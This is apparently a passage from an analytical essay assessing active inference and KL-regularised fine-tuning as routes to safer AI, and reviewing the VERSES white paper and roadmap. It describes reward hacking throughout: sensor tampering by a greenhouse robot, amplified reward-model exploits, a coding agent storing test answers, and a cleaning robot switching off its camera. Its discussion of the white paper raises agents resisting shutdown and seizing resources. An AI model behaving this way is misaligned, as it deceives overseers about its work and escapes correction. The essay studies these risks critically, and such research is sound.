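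His argument about uncertainty is stronger. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the agent's inference, so the agent has no principled way to doubt that the reward is correct. An agent with preferences inside its model could be unsure of them and look for evidence, much as the lever agent tries B to see whether it produces a reward. It might ask its owner before doing something drastic. To do this, it needs a range of hypotheses about what people want and a model of how their behaviour reveals it. An agent with a fixed preference distribution has neither, and is as certain of its goal as any reward maximiser.

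### Tampering with the sensors

An agent with preferences about observations can satisfy them by changing what it observes without changing the world. Suppose a robot looks after a cold greenhouse and wants the thermometer to read warm. It can run the heater, which warms the greenhouse 90% of the time, or tape a heat pack to the thermometer, which produces a warm reading every time. An agent that only maximises a reward based on the thermometer will use the heat pack.

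An agent that minimises expected free energy (EFE) has one reason not to tamper with the thermometer. After it runs the heater, an accurate thermometer shows whether the greenhouse has warmed up, and that information is worth 0.33. With the heat pack on, the reading reveals nothing about the greenhouse. The heat pack produces a warm reading more reliably, but the information outweighs this advantage as long as the agent prefers a warm reading by less than about 26 to 1. Above that ratio, the agent tapes on the heat pack. Seeking information therefore gives some protection against tampering, but only if the designer keeps the preferences fairly weak.

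The agent that Tschantz and colleagues built has preferences about the reward signal itself. In Mountain Car it can't interfere with that signal. A robot with the same kind of preferences that could interfere with its reward signal would satisfy them completely without doing its job.

The usual reply is to define the preferences over hidden states, as de Vries does. The robot's preference is then for a warm greenhouse, whatever the thermometer reads. If its model includes the effect of a heat pack, it predicts that taping one to the thermometer will leave the greenhouse cold, and it rejects the plan. This is an improvement because the robot now judges a plan by what it expects to happen in the world.

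But the agent has to infer the hidden state from its sensors. If its model treats the thermometer as always accurate, perhaps because nobody tampered with it in the training data, a warm reading will convince the agent that the greenhouse is warm. The heat pack then looks like a way to heat the greenhouse. The designer also has to find the right variable in the model. That is easy if an engineer built the model by hand and labelled a state "greenhouse temperature". A model that learns its own states has no such labels, and may have no single state for something like whether a patient is recovering. Reinforcement learning designers who define rewards on hidden states face the same two problems.

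There is little evidence on this question. De Vries's argument is theoretical. Torresan and colleagues do place preferences on states, but their agents see those states directly, so an agent cannot exploit a difference between its sensor readings and the world.

### Language models as reweighted distributions

Buckley's work on language models gives probabilities a more substantial role in specifying goals. After developers have trained a model to predict text, they commonly fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

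$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original or base model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model with the highest score is the base model reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

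Suppose the base model gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The weights are 0.7 × 1, 0.2 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives new probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37.

| Model | Probabilities of the three answers | Expected reward | KL divergence from base | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
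| Base model | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reweighted model | 0.35, 0.27, 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Pure reward maximiser | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

No model can score above 0.68, because the objective equals $\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$ and the divergence can't be negative. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states. It credits Korbak and colleagues for the discussion but notes that earlier work on control as inference already contained the result. The 2022 paper's contribution is mainly the interpretation.

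The last row shows what Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. It can happen even when the reward is not faulty. Even if the third answer is the best, people don't want a language model that can only produce one text.

In active inference terms, $\pi^*$ is a preference distribution, and fine-tuning makes the model's output match it. The log preference is $r/\beta+\ln\pi_0$ plus a constant, so the base model $\pi_0$ supplies part of the goal. This is the strongest argument for writing goals as probabilities, because the developer only has to specify what should change. The model keeps whatever else it learned from human writing, such as grammar and variety, unless the reward $r$ outweighs it.

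The same approach can express absolute rules. To stop a model from ever cursing, a developer can aim for a distribution that gives every text with a curse a probability of zero and rescales the rest. If only the third answer contains a curse, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.78 and 0.22. The paper prints the definition of this filter backwards, which would keep only the texts with curses. A probability of zero works here because the model chooses its own text, whereas for the agent with the breakable machine, it made every plan with any risk infinitely bad.

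Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that maximising reward without the KL penalty produces degenerate text, while a method that minimises a different KL divergence, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, does about as well as RLHF. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian result but points out that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the original. Training with the penalty can score higher on the proxy reward at that distance, but no higher on what people actually wanted. The Bayesian formula describes the model that training would produce if it ran to completion, and developers may stop before then.

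The prior also protects only partly against reward hacking. Suppose the base model gives an exploitative answer one time in a million, and every other answer has a reward of zero. If the reward model mistakenly gives the exploit a reward of 2, then with $\beta$ at 1 its probability rises about sevenfold, so it stays rare. If the mistaken reward is 20, the weight on the exploit grows by a factor of nearly half a billion, and the fine-tuned model gives that answer almost every time. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy that language models can exploit. They also cite studies in which the people comparing texts agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. When people disagree this often, it isn't clear what the correct target distribution would be.

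A larger team that included Buckley then tried building preferences into the base model itself. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, or fragments of text, for three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information and following a Python style guide. Of the five methods they tested, the best overall was to score each sentence or line of code, put a "good" or "bad" marker before it, and later generate text starting from the "good" marker, so the model could learn from bad text without imitating it. Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. On personal information, models trained this way throughout scored 0.0013, against 0.0018 when the feedback came only in the second half of training. Over ten rounds of searching for adversarial prompts, the text they drew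 out still got worse each round, with no sign of levelling off.

Later experiments found benefits in larger models. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined markers for harmful text with rewritten data and examples of refusals in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the same size and found that base models trained only on safe text were the least safe, which supports the 2023 decision to keep the bad text and label it. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when the interventions started 20% or 60% of the way through training, but starting at the beginning worked best when the markers also steered generation.

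Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the prior with stories and articles instead of markers. They made about 1% of the training data synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on this data chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the same model trained without the documents. After the same further training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 9% and 34%. Each test question described a situation and offered two written options, so the results measure what the model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model itself would do over a long task.

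## The 2022 white paper and the claim of safer, more transparent AI

In the white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston and colleagues propose a network in which people and machines reason with shared models of the world. They argue that the machines would be easier to inspect than today's AI and better at working with people. The paper, which VERSES funded, supports these claims with reasoning and reports no experiments.

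### From existence to superintelligence

The argument starts from what a thing needs to keep existing. A lizard survives only while its temperature and many other properties stay within certain bounds. To keep them there, it has to anticipate its surroundings, so Friston and colleagues credit it with an implicit generative model. Whenever the lizard observes what such a creature normally observes, it gains evidence for that model. They call this self-evidencing and define intelligence as the capacity to do it. In their view, this evidence is the only thing an intelligent system needs to optimise. They apply the idea broadly, granting in a footnote that even the inside of a rock "knows" that its environment is well below the melting point of rock.

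Bayesian reinforcement learning is then a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and very vague preferences about all others. The white paper presents active inference as an advance on this because an agent can satisfy many constraints instead of maximising one reward. But if reward maximisers are a special case of active inference agents, any failure possible for a reward maximiser is also possible for some active inference agent. Any gain in safety must come from the preferences and model that designers choose, since the general theory also allows unsafe choices.

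Friston and colleagues extend their account from one agent to a network by imagining someone locked in a large dark room who feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. Six friends spread around the room could reach that conclusion much faster by telling each other what they feel, provided their models all include the idea of an elephant. If they start out 1% sure of an elephant, and each touch is three times as likely if there is one as if there isn't, six touches multiply the odds by 729 and raise the belief to 88%, whether one person makes all six or six people make one each. In the proposed network, people and artificial agents take the place of the friends, and the artificial agents exchange probabilities.

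This works only if the reports are independent. If one friend touches something and the other five repeat what he told them, the right answer is 3%, but a listener who counts six touches still gets 88%. The white paper requires messages to include their origin, which would help, but an agent would also need to know who had been listening to whom. A footnote adds that agents with preferences about whom they talk to can form echo chambers.

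Friston and colleagues expect superintelligence to emerge from dense exchanges of this kind, with people taking part, rather than from one enormous model. They say the network must protect people's individuality for architectural reasons, because each person knows something that nobody else does. That is a reason to keep a variety of viewpoints, but not to leave people in charge or to look after anyone whose knowledge the network already has.

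### Alignment as a shared model

The white paper describes alignment as "aligning our value systems with those of hypothetical conscious AI agents". The term usually has a much broader meaning, which is getting AI systems to do what people intend. The white paper's definition leaves out the most familiar alignment failures, such as the coding agent that stores five test answers, because they don't require the AI to be conscious.

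Friston and colleagues treat the problem as one of sympathy. They argue that agents that share parts of their generative models can take each other's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to act together, and that shared goals emerge from these shared models. Whether shared goals do emerge depends on which parts the agents share. An active inference agent's preferences belong to its model, so two agents with identical models would have identical goals. But the proposal is to share only some parts, which may not include preferences. A good poker player, for example, models the other players' view of the table in detail in order to beat them. Friston and colleagues also look forward to AI that is curious about people and what they are likely to select. A system that can predict people's selections could use that ability to serve them better or to steer what they select.

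"Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" is more guarded about bias and power. Buckley and his co-authors accept that discriminatory data will produce biased systems whatever the technology, and that their proposed network raises questions about who holds authority and how to counter abuses of it. They don't think technical means can settle these matters, and expect them to require some combination of social policy, government regulation and ethical norms. Their discussion of ethics doesn't cover agents that stop people from switching them off, which is an odd omission from a paper that defines intelligence as gathering evidence for one's own existence. Even if a designer leaves survival out of an agent's preferences, staying switched on may still help the agent satisfy its other preferences.

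### Reading an agent's beliefs

An active inference agent can hold its beliefs as explicit probabilities over discrete states. An auditor could then ask how likely the agent thinks a given state is, and trace how each observation changed the answer. Friston and colleagues contrast this with "black boxes" whose users can't tell how confident they are. (A language model does assign a probability to every possible next word or fragment, but those are probabilities of text and not of facts.)

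The claim of transparency is right for a small, hand-built model such as the lizard's. But this transparency comes from how engineers build the model, and the free energy objective doesn't guarantee it. The white paper cites a result that all canonical neural networks minimise free energy. If so, minimising free energy can't distinguish a transparent system from a black box. The agent that Tschantz and colleagues tested on Half Cheetah in 2020 used neural networks as its world model, and their weights are no easier to interpret than those of any other neural network.

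The video-game agent in *AXIOM* is a good test of whether an agent can learn a model that people can read. It uses no neural networks. It describes each object on the screen with ten numbers, mostly for position, velocity, colour and size. It sorts the objects into types and learns rules for when an object's pattern of motion changes, such as when a ball gets close to a paddle. Every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant rules.

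The researchers ran the agent for 10,000 steps in each of ten games, both with and without the information gain term that makes it curious. They compared it with DreamerV3, a leading reinforcement learning agent that also learns a world model, and averaged the total rewards over ten runs.

| Game | Active inference agent | Same agent without curiosity | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −114 |
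| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −55 |

The agent beat DreamerV3 in seven games, tied in Jump and lost in Cross and Drive. The paper's text says that it scored higher or about the same in every game, which is wrong for at least Cross. The agent still did well for its size, with at most 1.6 million parameters against DreamerV3's 420 million. But the same team designed the agent and the games. The games have a few simple objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, and the agent's design assumes this. DreamerV3 starts without those assumptions and has to learn more from the same 10,000 steps.

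Removing curiosity raised the average score in eight of the ten games, though several of the differences are small. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that curiosity makes agents safer. The researchers explain that curiosity encouraged the agent to visit states that were informative but lost it points. In a game, that only lowers the score, but anyone making a safety case would have to rule it out.

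The evidence that people can read the model consists mostly of pictures. For the game Impact, *AXIOM* shows the agent's predictions for the next 32 frames as coloured objects on the screen. A map of where the agent expects to gain or lose points has a red patch at the bottom, where the player misses the ball. An experiment with the game Explode provides better evidence. Halfway through, the researchers changed the objects' colours, and the agent took them for new types and had to relearn how they moved. The researchers knew which part of the model used colour, so they could restore the agent's performance by having it identify objects by shape alone. A repair like that would be much harder in a network with 420 million weights. The paper doesn't test whether people who didn't build the agent can predict what it will do, or find a planted fault, by reading its model.

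Much of this legibility came from the researchers, who fixed which numbers stand for position and which for colour before the agent learned anything. They name their reliance on hand-built assumptions as a limitation, and want later agents to discover such structure from data so that those agents can play games like Minecraft. The variables in those agents would have no labels, so someone would have to work out what they mean, much as interpretability researchers do with neural networks now.

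Larger models also make it harder to trust the probabilities. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that exact beliefs require a great deal of computation, so agents approximate them. The agent in *AXIOM*, for example, treats its beliefs about different objects as independent. Suppose an agent's model implies that two doors share one lock, so both are locked or both are open, with even odds. If its approximate belief treats the doors as independent and gives each a 50% chance of being locked, it assigns some probability to one door being locked and the other open. That combination is impossible under the model, so free energy becomes infinite. Free energy is lowest when the agent is certain that both are locked, or certain that both are open. An auditor who asked about the first door could see a 100% probability that it is locked, when the correct probability is 50%.

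An agent can have a bad goal even if its model is perfectly legible. A cleaning robot's model might show a 99% chance that the fastest route will break a vase, while its preferences include nothing about vases. A person who reads this can stop the robot, but only if they look in time and know to check for vases. The agent in *AXIOM* pursues the game's score, as a reinforcement learning agent would. *AXIOM* compares the two kinds of agent on score, speed and size but not on safety, and the white paper offers no direct comparison either. A safety comparison wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give both kinds of agent the same flawed reward and count how often each exploits the flaw, with and without a person reading the model.

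### How much follows from first principles

Friston and colleagues derive their approach from the physics of things that persist, which would give it an authority that other AI designs lack. Buckley had already helped to question that physics. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) tested the principle on about the simplest systems it could apply to, with linear equations, weak interactions and some noise. Its four authors included Buckley, and all but Miguel Aguilera later co-authored the white paper.

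The free energy principle requires a boundary called a Markov blanket. Someone who knows the state of this boundary can learn nothing more about the outside of a thing from its inside. A lizard's skin can fail this condition, even though the lizard's core and the rock beneath it affect each other only through the skin. If the sun has shone all morning and a breeze has just cooled the skin, the core and the rock are both still warm. A warm core is then evidence of a warm rock, even to someone who knows the skin's exact temperature. Aguilera and colleagues found that the boundary condition and a related condition on how the system circulates both hold only in a narrow range of systems. In these systems, agent and environment have to influence each other symmetrically, which living things don't normally do.

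They also object that the principle uses the average motion of a system, given the state of its boundary, as a guide to how a particular system will behave. A particular system's behaviour also depends on its history. In one of their examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average motion points away from it. In the weakly coupled systems they studied, the average and the actual behaviour agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it, which rules out action.

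Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, who also co-wrote the white paper, replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022). They accept the results but blame the confusion over averages on misleading notation in an earlier paper, and argue that the principle never depended on that step. They add that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. Friston seems not to have published a direct reply. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), which he wrote with several colleagues, restates the principle in terms of a system's whole path through time. This partly answers the objection about history, but the conclusion is still that certain kinds of things look as if they are making inferences. In *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* (2023), the critics reply that their main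 contribution was to show why the theory needs testing on specific models.

A later review, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't provide instructions for throwing a ball. According to the review, the free energy principle, as a mathematical statement, isn't falsifiable.

This defence protects the principle but weakens the white paper's argument. If the principle describes rocks and ordinary neural networks as well as active inference agents, it gives engineers no reason to prefer one design to another. The critique doesn't undermine the agents, because engineers program them to minimise free energy whether or not natural systems do. Aguilera and colleagues likewise say that theories such as active inference don't depend entirely on the principle's mathematics, although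 much of the support for these theories comes from it.

### Whether simulated agents want anything

Alex Kiefer, the white paper's third author, has since argued that software agents, including those that minimise free energy, lack real motives. A digital chip forces each transistor into a 0 or 1 so that random fluctuations can't disturb the program. *On the possibility of deep alignment* argues that living things use such fluctuations, which build up from small scales to drive behaviour at larger ones. Kiefer compares this to a fire, which someone has to light and feed but which then grows by itself. In his view, a simulated agent lacks this self-sustaining process. To have motives of its own, it would need hardware whose physics directly carries out its thinking, so its mind could not outlast that hardware.

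Kiefer would expect an AI without real motives to hack its rewards. He gives the example of a cleaning robot that switches off its camera so it won't register any mess. He also imagines a powerful text predictor that seizes resources so that it receives only easily predictable inputs. He adds in a footnote, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'."

The joke is fair when applied to an agent whose only preference is for predictability. The larger argument is less convincing, because people have real motives and still exploit proxies, as when a school under pressure to raise exam results teaches pupils to pass the exam and little else. An agent can also do damage without caring about anything. Kiefer finds it reassuring that, on his account, machines that can easily copy their knowledge can't be sophisticated agents, but an unsophisticated agent could still harm people.

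If he is right, the white paper's network has a problem, because it relies on artificial agents that both share knowledge easily and are sympathetic to their users. Friston and colleagues do list brain-like hardware as a final step of implementation, but in 2022 they called it aspirational even for the first stage of their roadmap.

### The roadmap and the end of VERSES

That roadmap has four stages, and the dates changed between the version of December 2022 and the version of January 2024.

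| Stage | What the AI can do | Date in the 2022 version | Date in the 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Respond to its senses, and plan for information and preferred outcomes | 2 years (December 2024) | 6 months (July 2024) |
| Sophisticated | Plan around what it will come to believe | 4 years (December 2026) | 1 year (January 2025) |
| Sympathetic | Take the perspective of its users | 8 years (December 2030) | 2 years (January 2026) |
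| Shared | Form a collective intelligence with people and other AI | 16 years (December 2038) | 8 years (January 2032) |

The first three deadlines have passed under the 2024 dates, but only the first has clearly passed under the original dates, with the second falling in December 2026. It is hard to say whether anyone met them, because the 2022 table doesn't specify whether a stage is complete when researchers have working software or only when people use it widely. The definitions are also easier to satisfy than the labels suggest. Friston and colleagues equate the sophisticated stage with artificial general intelligence, but the Sophisticated Inference planner, which found its way through the small maze with the cue, already fits their description.

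VERSES AI won't finish the roadmap, because it announced in June 2026 that it would end its AI research and development. It cited its limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its product development and the time it would take to earn revenue. David Scott said the company was already extremely short of cash when he became interim chief executive in February. He had spent four months looking for investors, a merger or buyers for its assets, without success. The company's president and its chief technology officer resigned over disagreements with the board, including one about unpaid wages. Friston, the chief science officer, also resigned. The announcement gives no separate reason for his departure and doesn't mention Buckley.

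The collapse is weak evidence against active inference, because companies often run out of money even when their technology is good. Suppose a company like VERSES would fail 80% of the time if active inference were a good basis for AI products, and 95% of the time if it weren't. Someone who was 50% confident that it was a good basis should then drop only to about 46%. The remark about product development counts against the technology a little more than the shortage of cash does. But the announcement contains no technical results, and a product that is safe and easy to inspect can still be late or unprofitable.
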